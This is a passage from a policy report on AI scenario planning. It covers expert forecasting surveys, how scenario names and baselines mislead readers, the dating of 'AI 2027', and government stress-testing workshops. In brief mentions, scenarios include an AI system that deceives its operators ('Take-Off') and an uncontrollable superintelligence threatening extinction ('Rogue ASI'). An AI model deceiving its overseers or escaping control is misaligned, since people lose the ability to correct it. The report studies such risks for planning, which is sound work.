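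AI planners have no close equivalent of climate sensitivity. The best candidate is probably the growth of the time horizon, but its doubling time has changed within a few years. By the standard of Lempert and colleagues, most of what an AI scenario describes belongs with the social forces.

### What AI scenario writers do now

The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its 2030 scenarios as out of scope. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts, gives a wide range for progress by 2030. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the OECD's four scenarios because of the uncertainty. They conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four.

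But the OECD team did gather some evidence about likelihood by interviewing nine experts about the level of performance they expected in 2030. Their expectations matched the two middle scenarios, Progress Slows and Progress Continues, although all nine thought a wide range was plausible. The team reports this in a late chapter. In the executive summary, it says only that the experts agreed that no scenario could be discounted, so a minister who read only the summary would not learn which outcomes they expected.

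Nine people are too few to support percentages, and they expressed low confidence in their predictions. The summary could still have mentioned what they expected.

### A panel that gave numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting through surveys and tournaments, took the opposite approach. In the summer of 2025 it began asking a panel of experts for regular forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 members, who came from computer science, economics, industry and policy and included highly cited researchers and technical staff at leading AI companies.

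The panel read three descriptions of AI in 2030. With slow progress, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes with occasional help. With moderate progress, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days. With rapid progress, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and it can do years of research in months or less. The descriptions cover capability and leave out deployment. An ability counts only if AI can perform the task about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

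The institute then asked the experts what percentage of the panel (LEAP) would choose each description as the best match when asked at the end of 2030. On average, they answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

The institute first reported these figures as the chance of each scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a share of panellists is not a probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert is certain that AI in 2030 will fall just short of the rapid description, so that 40% of the panel will choose rapid and 60% moderate. She should answer 40% for rapid, even though she thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will choose it. The institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario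 (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The post also argued that many respondents had probably misread the question because it was so long, so some of the answers may be ordinary probabilities.

Another critic argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that even the slow description was extremely aggressive. That complaint now looks weaker for software, since the best systems had a 12-hour time horizon on METR's tidy tasks by February 2026, but it is fairer for household robots. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow description still had to choose it, so the 28% also covers futures in which AI hardly improves.

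The institute used the same three descriptions in a later survey, run with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago from October 2025 to February 2026. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people which description a panel of experts would judge the best match. Their sample included 69 economists, 52 people who worked in AI companies or AI policy, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments.

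| Group | Survey | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (expected share of panel) | Summer 2025 | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists | October 2025 to February 2026 | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | October 2025 to February 2026 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | October 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The two surveys had different respondents and handled the question differently, so the lower figures for rapid progress do not mean that experts changed their minds. The second survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it, so those who did may not be typical of their profession.

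Where the Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same people the same question twice, their expectations have risen. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panellists' ratings of AI's likely impact on society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

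### Why a story cannot carry a probability

The full description of rapid progress includes an AI that writes a prize-worthy novel and negotiates the film rights, driverless taxis that are 99.9% safer than human drivers, and robots that fix the plumbing while washing the dishes. If a scenario contains ten such events, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty events it is about 1%, and adding dates and company names soon brings it close to zero. A scenario like *AI 2027* makes many more than twenty claims, so even people who find it convincing should not expect all of it to come true.

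Readers often judge a scenario more likely when it includes more events, although adding an event can't make it more likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be broken off at 0.47%, more than three times as high, although this could only happen if relations were broken off. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine. Scenario writers supply causes on purpose, so a probability attached directly to their story would probably be too high.

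The panel could give sensible probabilities because the question asked which of the three scenarios would best match the future. The rapid-progress scenario therefore covers every future that is closer to its description than to the other two, including futures in which robots never learn to do plumbing. A class of outcomes this broad can easily have a 14% chance.

Probabilities also have to add up to 100%, so the scenario classes must cover every possible future without overlapping. Hobbs and colleagues say that their "broad scenario classes" do not cover every plausible future. They also give the example of progress that continues rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus, which could count as either Progress Continues or Progress Stalls. Someone would have to settle such cases before an expert could give each class a probability.

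Planners can attach probabilities by dividing the possible futures into classes according to a measurement and using each scenario to illustrate one class. For example, they could ask for the chances that the software time horizon at the end of 2030 will be under a working week, between a week and a month, or over a month. They should publish the boundaries with the percentages, because moving a boundary from one month to two would change the percentages even if nobody's views about AI had changed.

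### Ranges, rankings and conditions

Planners can give some idea of likelihood without a single precise figure, for example by reporting the range of expert opinion. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the middle half of the superforecasters put the chance of rapid progress between 5% and 15%. Among AI experts, the middle half put the chance of slow progress between 16.5% and 60%. An average would hide that some experts think slow progress is improbable while others expect it.

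Ranking the scenarios requires even less of the experts. All the groups in the table considered rapid progress the least likely scenario, but they disagreed on the order of the other two. Superforecasters leaned slightly towards slow progress and economists towards moderate. The surveys therefore support naming the least likely scenario, but not a full ranking. The climate modellers offer a similarly partial ranking, saying they expect readers to consider their highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those between. But an emergency planner needs to know whether the least likely scenario has a chance of 14% or one in a million, which a ranking does not show.

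Probabilities can also depend on a stated policy, which answers much of Grubler and Nakicenovic's objection. Scientists who calculate what would follow from each policy do not have to guess which one governments will choose. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) did this for carbon dioxide targets, citing a study in which 5% of model runs passed a threshold for West Antarctic melting if concentrations levelled off near 450 parts per million. An AI planner could similarly ask for the chance of a serious cyberattack with and without a licensing law.

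Existing AI surveys more often make forecasts conditional on how fast capability grows. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The median forecasts of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 were $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

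These pairs do not measure the effect of faster progress alone, because respondents may have considered that a world with rapid progress could also have weaker regulation or more rivalry between states.

Karger and colleagues found another reason to ask conditional questions. Experts' forecasts for the economy in 2050 differed mainly because they disagreed about the effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now, but individual forecasts vary widely. Most of the disagreement would remain even if an employment ministry knew the exact chance of rapid progress.

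Much smaller exercises have combined scenarios with forecasts in the same way. METR (2025) worked with the institute on a pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the effects of AI given several hypothetical test results. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wrote four scenarios for 2030 and asked forecasters about them. On average, five or six people answered each question. The two organisations warned that the results had "low to moderate resilience". With so few answers, one more participant could noticeably move the median.

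Even a carefully worded question about policy can miss what people care about. In the survey on major risks, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because the models had already been released.

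### Likelihood in words

Some writers prefer words such as "unlikely" because they sound less precise than percentages. The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean a chance of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand phrases such as "very likely" as the IPCC intends. In a 2009 experiment, 223 volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probability that each one was meant to convey. Some could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical range printed in the sentence. People tended to give estimates closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as less certain and "very unlikely" as more probable. Printing the range in the sentence helped more than providing the table.

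In 2014, the team published a larger test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again took the probability words to mean something closer to 50% than intended, and the error was again smaller when the sentence contained both the word and the numbers.

These readers were mostly laypeople, and officials who use risk assessments every week may do better. But AI scenario writers usually give their readers no table. In 2023, the Government Office for Science called superintelligence by 2030 possible but not likely, which could mean 30% or 1%. If readers interpret such phrases as closer to 50% than intended, they will take a remote scenario more seriously than its writers do. Printing "unlikely (5–15%)" is easy if the writers can agree on the range.

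### When silence misleads and when numbers do

Omitting probabilities does the most harm when an extreme scenario circulates without the rest of its set. Readers of RCP8.5 needed to know that a lower baseline was more likely, as van Vuuren later told Hausfather, and a rough ranking would have been enough to show this. Probabilities also matter when a department has one budget and cannot hedge. If it can pay either for retraining in a few trades or for a national system of income support, it has to judge how likely mass unemployment is. If it doesn't state that judgement, people who might correct it can't see it. Lempert and colleagues concede that the conventional method, in which analysts estimate probabilities and then choose the best policy, is probably more useful when there are few chances to hedge.

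False precision does harm when someone uses a probability to discard a scenario. A department that ignored every scenario below 15% would have kept the rapid-progress scenario after the 2025 panel and dropped it after the economists' survey a few months later, without any new evidence that AI was slowing down. Experts also routinely underestimate uncertainty, as Lempert and colleagues point out, so the true range is probably wider than the published one.

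Climate researchers had this argument again in 2020, when Hausfather and Peters recommended assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert replied in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis for a climate risk assessment* (2020) that a single set of best estimates could give decision makers a false sense of certainty, and that they would face costly adjustments if the world turned out differently. This is a good argument against building a sea wall for one expected future, but a weaker one against publishing several groups' estimates next to the scenarios, with each sample's date and size, since readers can then see how much the groups disagree.

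A percentage also leaves out the reasons behind it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, people who gave similar forecasts often disagreed deeply about why. Some saw the boom in data centres as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies grow their revenue without hiring. An official who knows only the percentage cannot tell whether a fall in AI companies' share prices should change the forecast.

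## Names and baselines, and how readers take them

Even when planners publish no probabilities, readers look for hints about likelihood in scenario names. A minister who hears that officials tested a policy against scenarios called Medium and High will probably assume that they expect Medium. She may also take a name as a sign of how a scenario ranks within the set, whether its writers approve of it, and whether it will happen if nobody acts. The label "business as usual" made RCP8.5 look like a default, although its developers had offered it as a high-emissions case.

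### Levels, trends, stories and dates

| Type of name | Example | What readers learn | What they may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | High, Medium, Low | How the scenarios rank on one measure | Medium is the most likely |
| Trend | Progress Continues | How the future differs from the recent past | This is the default and needs no special cause |
| Story | Take-Off, Open Frontier | The main event or theme | The writers like or fear this future |
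| Date | *AI 2027* | When the main events happen | The writers are confident about the year |

Level names such as High work fairly well in climate research because readers know that High means high emissions. An AI scenario called High could have high capability, high deployment or high risk. Even when the measure is stated, people use "high" differently. Britain's health department says it assumed high AI capability when it adapted the official scenarios, but two of the three it chose score only 3 out of 5 for capability.

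When a scenario is named for a trend, readers can confuse the rate of progress with the level AI has reached. In the Government Office for Science's Slow Burn scenario, "AI progress slows", but only after 2028, and by 2030 AI writes nearly all code. An official who reads that progress slows might expect the AI of 2030 to resemble today's.

The word "Continues" also makes one scenario look normal and the others look like departures that need explaining. Yet the office notes that much recent progress may come from equally rapid growth in the computing power used to develop AI. If so, Progress Continues requires companies to keep buying much more computing power every year, while Progress Slows might only require their spending to grow more slowly.

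Story names are easier to remember and imply no ranking, but they often sound good or bad. The office encourages readers to ask which scenario is best for the UK, and Augmented Growth sounds like a success, so some officials may treat it as a target. Open Frontier sounds inviting, but in that scenario states and criminals run cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Economists have long used "take-off" for the start of sustained growth in a poor country, but the British Take-Off scenario includes an AI system that deceives its operators. The Centre for Future Generations also has a Take-Off scenario, so two officials discussing "Take-Off" could have different scenarios in mind.

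A summary can also imply a probability when a report has chosen not to give one. The British office treats likelihood as out of scope, but it summarises Slow Burn as a scenario in which AI "causes less disruption than expected". A reader could reasonably conclude that officials expect more disruption and therefore consider Slow Burn unlikely. The wording "AI causes limited disruption" would avoid that implication.

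### What "current trends continue" means for AI

"Baseline" has several meanings even within the British document. The Government Office for Science wants departments to use all five scenarios as a shared baseline, while the health department uses the term to mean a single assumption about capability. Analysts who compare policies against a baseline often describe it as the continuation of current trends, which could mean at least three things for AI.

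Suppose an analyst starts with the 12-hour time horizon of February 2026 and wants a baseline for February 2028. If she assumes that capability stays constant, the baseline is 12 hours. If she assumes that the doubling time stays constant, she has to choose which doubling time to use. The office cites about 7 months, but its own figures for March 2024 and February 2026 imply about 3 months. A 7-month doubling time gives about 3.43 doublings in 24 months and a baseline of about 129 hours (12 × 2³·⁴³).

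She could also assume that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as in the OECD's Progress Accelerates scenario. If the first doubling takes 7 months, about 3.98 doublings fit into the 24 months, which gives 190 hours.

| What continues | Time horizon in February 2028, first doubling 7 months | Time horizon in February 2028, first doubling 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| The current level of capability | 12 hours | 12 hours |
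| The current doubling time | 129 hours | 3,072 hours |
| Acceleration, with each doubling 10% shorter | 190 hours | about 480,000 hours |

After two years, these baselines range from a day and a half of work to more than two centuries. The highest figure is absurd as a forecast, for the same reasons that made the OECD's accelerating curve break down. But even without acceleration, the middle row ranges from about three weeks of full-time work to a year and a half. Over two years, the choice between a 7-month and a 3-month doubling time matters more than whether a 7-month doubling time shrinks by 10% at each step.

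An analyst can use a baseline of constant AI capability to estimate how much would change if AI stopped improving and firms merely caught up with what it can already do. This baseline is a poor choice for a law that will take effect in 2028, but many departments probably use it without noticing, because leaving AI progress out of a plan amounts to assuming there will be none. Analysts should therefore state the assumptions in a baseline's name, for example "7-month doubling, no new UK law", instead of calling it "business as usual".

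### Why detailed scenarios seem likely

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Forecasters in the study still judged a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break more likely than the break alone.

They made the same mistake about oil. One group put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption in 1983 at 0.22%. Another group put the chance of such a fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. In a similar test with 245 students, half gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and the other half gave a 3.1% chance to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

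These comparisons have a weakness, because different people judged the two versions. Students who read about the earthquake learned of a cause the others may not have considered, so the lower estimate could be the mistaken one. If so, the extra detail corrected an oversight.

Tversky and Kahneman also ran tests that avoid this problem. They asked 115 students which of two statements about a man picked at random from a health survey was more probable: that he had had at least one heart attack, or that he had had at least one heart attack and was over 55. 58% wrongly chose the second. When the age belonged to a different man, and so no longer helped explain the heart attack, only 29% made the mistake. People seem to be misled mainly by details that fit together, which scenario writers work hard to produce.

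The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such biases can disappear if researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, has some sympathy with his wider programme but much less with his attempt to discredit the original findings. Asking for percentages did not eliminate the bias in the heart-attack problem. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher percentage for men who had had a heart attack and were over 55 than for all men who had had a heart attack. Planners might do better by asking in how many of 100 possible futures an event occurs, although 100 versions of 2030 are harder to picture than 100 men in a survey.

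Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main tool for judging probability. They also warned that people overestimate a careful plan's chance of success, because the plan follows one sequence of likely steps, while failure can happen in many ways that each seem unlikely. An AI scenario in which every safety check works may therefore sound more probable than it is.

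### How working through scenarios changes judgement

In 1993, the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker suggested that scenario planning uses one bias to counter another. Planners tend to be overconfident, but if a coherent story makes a neglected future seem more likely, they may consider a wider range of outcomes. The MBA students in his experiments gave wider ranges after using scenarios.

Three years later, Kuhn and Sniezek got the opposite result. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like world population and the murder rate in Chicago decades ahead. Students who had read at least one scenario were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students were forecasting matters they knew better. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

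Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied experts whose recommendations American transport agencies intended to use. The experts judged investments such as roads, railway lines and ports over a 30-year horizon. Before the workshop, each expert answered a questionnaire and read one scenario. They discussed that scenario in the morning, compared it with the others in the afternoon, and answered the same questions again after each session.

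The experts' average confidence hardly changed after they saw scenarios. At an ocean port, it was 81.1% before and 81.4% after they had seen several scenarios, although 198 of 285 individual judgements had changed.

The morning session tended to move experts' opinions towards their group's view of an investment. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group considered useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable, compared with 47% across all investments. For investments that the group considered wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been certain at the start changed about 37% of their judgements, compared with an average of 71%.

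Another workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether several scenarios made people prefer flexible plans. Before the workshop, 65% of recommendations were for the least flexible option, which committed money to specific projects. Afterwards, that share fell to 50%, and the share for a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

Phadnis and colleagues had no control group, so a day of discussion with knowledgeable peers might have had similar effects without any scenarios. Their statistics for the federal workshop also seem to overstate how certain the results are. The 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people, who each judged 13 types of infrastructure, and one person's answers are unlikely to be independent of each other. The experts were using the scenarios for the first time, and nobody would hold them accountable for their advice.

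Still, the results are a good reason not to give each official a single scenario. If an employment ministry studies only the scenario it calls the baseline, its staff may come to prefer the policies that work in that scenario, whether or not they think it is likely.

### Is the middle scenario taken as the forecast?

Planners often worry that readers will treat the middle of three scenarios as a prediction. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether readers do this, but common practice encourages it. EBSCO's *Scenario analysis* describes the usual set as a base case, a best case and a worst case, and IBM's *What is scenario planning?* lists optimistic, pessimistic and "best guess" scenarios. A manager who learned the method from such guides would be right to read the middle scenario as a forecast. *Scenario forecasting*, in the OTexts forecasting textbook, also describes best, middle and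 worst cases as usual, but it warns that each scenario may have a low probability.

The surveys of AI experts do not settle the question. Economists favoured the moderate scenario, but superforecasters did not. The economists may have had good reasons to expect moderate progress.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would show one group descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and another group the moderate and rapid descriptions plus an even faster one. If the second group expected more progress, the position of a scenario would be influencing their forecasts. Until somebody does this, planners should assume that some readers will favour the middle scenario. Using an even number of scenarios is an easy precaution, though readers can still average the middle two.

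Augmented Growth is the third of five scenarios in the British set. It scores 3 for capability and is the most pleasant of the five, so an optimistic minister could easily mistake it for the official forecast.

### What the date in *AI 2027* meant

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI progress through the end of 2027 and has two endings, Race and Slowdown. Its website drew nearly a million visits, and US Vice President JD Vance reportedly read the scenario, according to *AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026). Many more people probably know the title than have read it.

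*AI 2027* has a title that suggests more certainty about the year than its writers had. The launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers, gave about a 50% chance that 2027 would end without even a superhuman coder, an AI system better at programming than the best people in an AI company.

Eli Lifland, another of the writers, described their approach in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). They tried to describe what they thought most likely on broad matters such as timing and government involvement, though he said people could debate whether that meant the median or the mode. They then added details that they considered individually unlikely. For example, he recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goals that AI systems develop in the story.

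A forecast's mode and median can be several years apart. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the year by which the chance reaches one half. Suppose a forecaster gives a breakthrough a 10% chance in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% over later years and never. Her mode is 2027, but the cumulative chance is only 30% by the end of that year and passes 50% in 2029. She could set a scenario in 2027 and give 2029 as her median without contradicting herself.

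When the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median, which exaggerates any delay. They also attributed the forecast shown by default on the group's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's assumptions. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the group posted in January 2026, responds to such articles, including one in The Guardian headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The group accepted part of the blame, because it had not reported its old medians or new modes very prominently, and it changed the website's default.

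Their expectations had moved later. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* reports that by mid-2025 Kokotajlo's median was around 2030, but that figure and his earlier 50% estimate may refer to different milestones. A headline about a delay therefore had some basis, but the size of the delay can be measured only by comparing estimates for the same milestone.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised this estimate to about 70–90%.

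These grades translate into rough dates. *AI 2027* has superhuman coders arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same progress would take 35 months and end in March 2028. At 70–90%, it would end between mid-2027 and early 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, so they only illustrate what the grades mean.

A single pace also hides large differences between measures. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario, while uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI developers' work, was well behind. But the AI Futures Project thinks it may have graded uplift too harshly. Its starting estimate, for early 2025, was too high because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, so progress since then looked smaller than it was.

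The group's latest forecasts also assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, which a reader who sees only the dates cannot know. If a government halted training for a year and AI arrived late, that would not show the forecasts were wrong.

Anthropic's prediction that very powerful AI could arrive by early 2027 is similarly confusing. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that phrases such as "we expect" suggest a chance above 50%, while other Anthropic statements sound less confident. Without a stated probability, people will disagree about how wrong Anthropic was if such AI hasn't arrived by then.

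The date in the title of *AI 2027* made the scenario easy to remember and helped attract public scrutiny. The scenario also deserves credit for predictions specific enough to grade. But the dates could have stayed in the text, with the odds beside the title. If 2027 ends without superhuman coders, many people will say the scenario failed, although Kokotajlo had considered that outcome about as likely as not.

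### A label for a scenario

Planners can prevent some of these misunderstandings by printing a short label with each scenario wherever it appears. The label below is for Augmented Growth, which readers could mistake for a forecast or a target.

| Item | Label for Augmented Growth |
|---|---|
| Capability in 2030 | AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. In fields such as software, it completes work that could take an experienced person a month or longer. |
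| Deployment in 2030 | Businesses and public services use AI heavily, although a shortage of computing power limits where they can use it. People stay involved in most tasks. |
| Policy assumption | The UK government takes no new action. Allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes nations, agree on safety standards. |
| Reason for inclusion | The office added it in 2026 to balance the risks in the other scenarios with opportunities. |
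| Likelihood statement | Not estimated. Its position in the middle of the set does not make it the most likely. |
| Evidence date | Published in June 2026, using a time horizon measured in February 2026. |
| Intended use | Testing policies alongside the other four scenarios. It is not a forecast or an agreed government target. |

The Government Office for Science supplies nearly all of this information, but spreads it across a long document. The warnings about the middle position and the target are additions. The two policy assumptions conflict because the UK belongs to the Five Eyes, which is easy to see when they are placed side by side.

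People will still shorten the label when they talk or make slides, so the office could choose a subtitle in advance that contains the most important parts, such as "Augmented Growth: month-long tasks, human review, likelihood not estimated".

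## Testing a policy against the scenarios

Officials usually start with a stress test, in which they imagine a plan operating in each scenario and note where it would work and where it would fail. Government planners also call this wind tunnelling, after the way engineers test model aircraft. If every plan fails in some scenario, officials also need a decision rule to choose between them, and the result can depend heavily on the most extreme scenario in the set.

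### Two hours and a table

The Government Office for Science's Futures Toolkit describes a workshop for up to 16 people who know the policy area. An organiser spends about 20 minutes explaining the scenarios and 10 minutes on the policy options and their aims. Participants split into groups, ideally one for each scenario, and spend an hour judging every option as if their scenario had come true. They call each option robust, redundant or in need of modification, and give reasons. They may not change the scenario to make a favourite policy work. In the last half hour, the organiser collects the verdicts in a table.

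Officials can proceed with options that work in every scenario and should revise those that work in none. If an option works only in some scenarios, they can modify it or keep it as a contingency plan.

The verdicts below are invented, but the conditions behind them come from the five British scenarios for 2030.

| Option | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
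|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain office workers as programmers | Will not work | Will not work | Will not work | Will not work | Will not work |
| Retrain office workers for care jobs | Redundant | Robust | Modify | Modify | Modify |
| Income support that grows with unemployment | Robust | Robust | Robust | Modify | Modify |

Training programmers fails in every scenario because AI writes nearly all code even in the two slowest. Training care workers would help little in Slow Burn, where AI mostly replaces junior staff in a few sectors. In Augmented Growth, AI creates many new jobs, so some workers may need different training. In Transformation Economy, the Government Office for Science assumes that only half the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones, so the care training scheme would need to be much larger and would still not be enough.

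Income support costs little when few people claim it. But in the Transformation Economy scenario, income tax revenue falls just as claims rise, so officials would need another way to pay for the support. They could easily miss this problem if they tested the policy only against a normal recession.

The British guidance is inconsistent in how it labels its most negative verdict. The toolkit uses "redundant", but the blank form in the Government Office for Science's *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024) uses "will not work". Groups should probably use both labels, because an unnecessary policy wastes some money, while a policy that fails can leave people without protection.

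The workshop timetable in the Government Office for Science's *Policy Stress-testing* (2024) leaves ten minutes for everyone to discuss the combined results, so the workshop can't examine much in depth. The toolkit calls a single workshop "a rough and ready process" and says that complex policies may need several rounds.

The Environment Agency's *Future of environmental monitoring* (2024) describes a two-hour stress test in which 21 people from the agency and other government bodies assessed plans, such as real-time monitoring with networked sensors, against four scenarios for wireless technology. Each of four groups judged two plans in two scenarios and listed events that might force the agency to change a plan. If there were four plans, the groups could cover each combination of plan and scenario only once, so about five people made each judgement and no second group checked it.

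The Government Office for Science also suggests testing plans against three kinds of shock: a policy that officials expect to work fails, a trend they expect to continue stops, or something they don't expect happens. For example, officials may expect the big technology companies to catch up quickly with any rival that gets ahead. They could ask what would happen to their own plans if those companies couldn't catch up. These tests let officials consider extreme events without writing another full scenario.

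### A Canadian exercise on national security

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry met in Ottawa to work through scenarios for 2030. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the exercise and its results.

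The organisers combined five rates of capability growth, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers. They kept five of the 30 combinations, favouring extreme ones because these are harder to handle and governments tend to neglect them.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Only slightly better than in 2026, but more reliable and widely used | Misuse |
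| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many computer tasks, and possibly close to a breakthrough | Accidents, and people gradually losing influence over decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligent systems under human control | War |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligent system under human control | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | At least one artificial superintelligence (ASI) that nobody can control | Human extinction |

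The set contains no scenario in which AI stays at roughly human level for several years, because the organisers expected superintelligence to follow almost immediately. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also consider three of their five scenarios unrealistic. They think a stall is unlikely given recent progress, and they doubt that people could learn to control a superintelligence by 2030. They included the two scenarios with controllable superintelligence, Hypercompetition and Hyperpower, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. This is a good reason to discuss them, but a department that wanted a range of plausible pathways would need a different set.

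Participants who discussed AI Stall concluded that wider use of AI would transform national security even if the technology barely improved. The group that imagined the United States with the only superintelligence saw nuclear war as the main risk, because a rival might attack before the gap became too large. Some also thought a false belief that a country had superintelligence could start a conflict. The discussion of Chinese control was less useful because participants identified no benefits and assumed that American control would be safer for Canada.

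The main recommendation was that governments should start preparing now for the full range of scenarios, including human-level AI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide the possible measures into two groups. "No regrets" policies, such as protecting computer systems from cyberattacks, would help in most or all of the scenarios, while "necessary bets", such as an international agreement that could stop anyone from building superintelligence, matter mainly in one. Governments would normally carry out the "no regrets" policies and only get the bets ready, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments may need to start both as soon as possible.

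They call the costs of acting now "relatively modest" compared with the stakes, but give no estimates. Some of the bets also conflict. For AI Stall, they recommend removing regulatory obstacles to speed up AI adoption, while for Precarious Precipice they recommend international limits on overall adoption if necessary. Each group seems to have proposed measures mainly for the scenario it was discussing. This is a good way to find options, but a stress test would also assess how each measure performs in the other four scenarios.

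Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments would be irresponsible to have no plans for human-level AI or superintelligence if there is even a 5% chance of either arriving within five years. This is a persuasive argument for making plans, which costs little, but a 5% chance alone can't justify an expensive policy.

### How central banks turn a scenario into a loss

Financial regulators have more experience of estimating losses under scenarios. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that regulators and banks use in stress tests. It had 144 members in March 2025, according to Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS short-term scenarios for central banks & supervisors*. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* describes the seven scenarios in the NGFS's long-term set of November 2024 as plausible futures, not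 forecasts. In some, governments cut emissions early and steadily. In others, they act late and abruptly, or let the climate warm much further.

Global Credit Data (2026) divides the work into four steps: set the objectives, choose and design the scenarios, estimate the economic and financial effects, then communicate and use the results. Suppose a bank has lent €100 million to a steelmaker and tests a scenario in which governments suddenly raise the price of carbon emissions. The bank estimates that the steelmaker's chance of default rises from 2% to 5%. If a default would cost the bank 40% of the loan, its expected loss rises from €0.8 million to €2 million. The bank repeats this for its other loans and adds up the results.

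A bank testing its loans against a scenario has to decide whether to keep them fixed throughout, which regulators call a static balance sheet, or to assume that it would stop lending to risky firms as conditions changed. Keeping the loans fixed shows how exposed the bank is today, but a bank is unlikely to leave its lending unchanged for 30 years. Officials testing an AI policy must likewise decide whether to assume that it stays as written until 2030 or that ministers would amend it once it started to fail.

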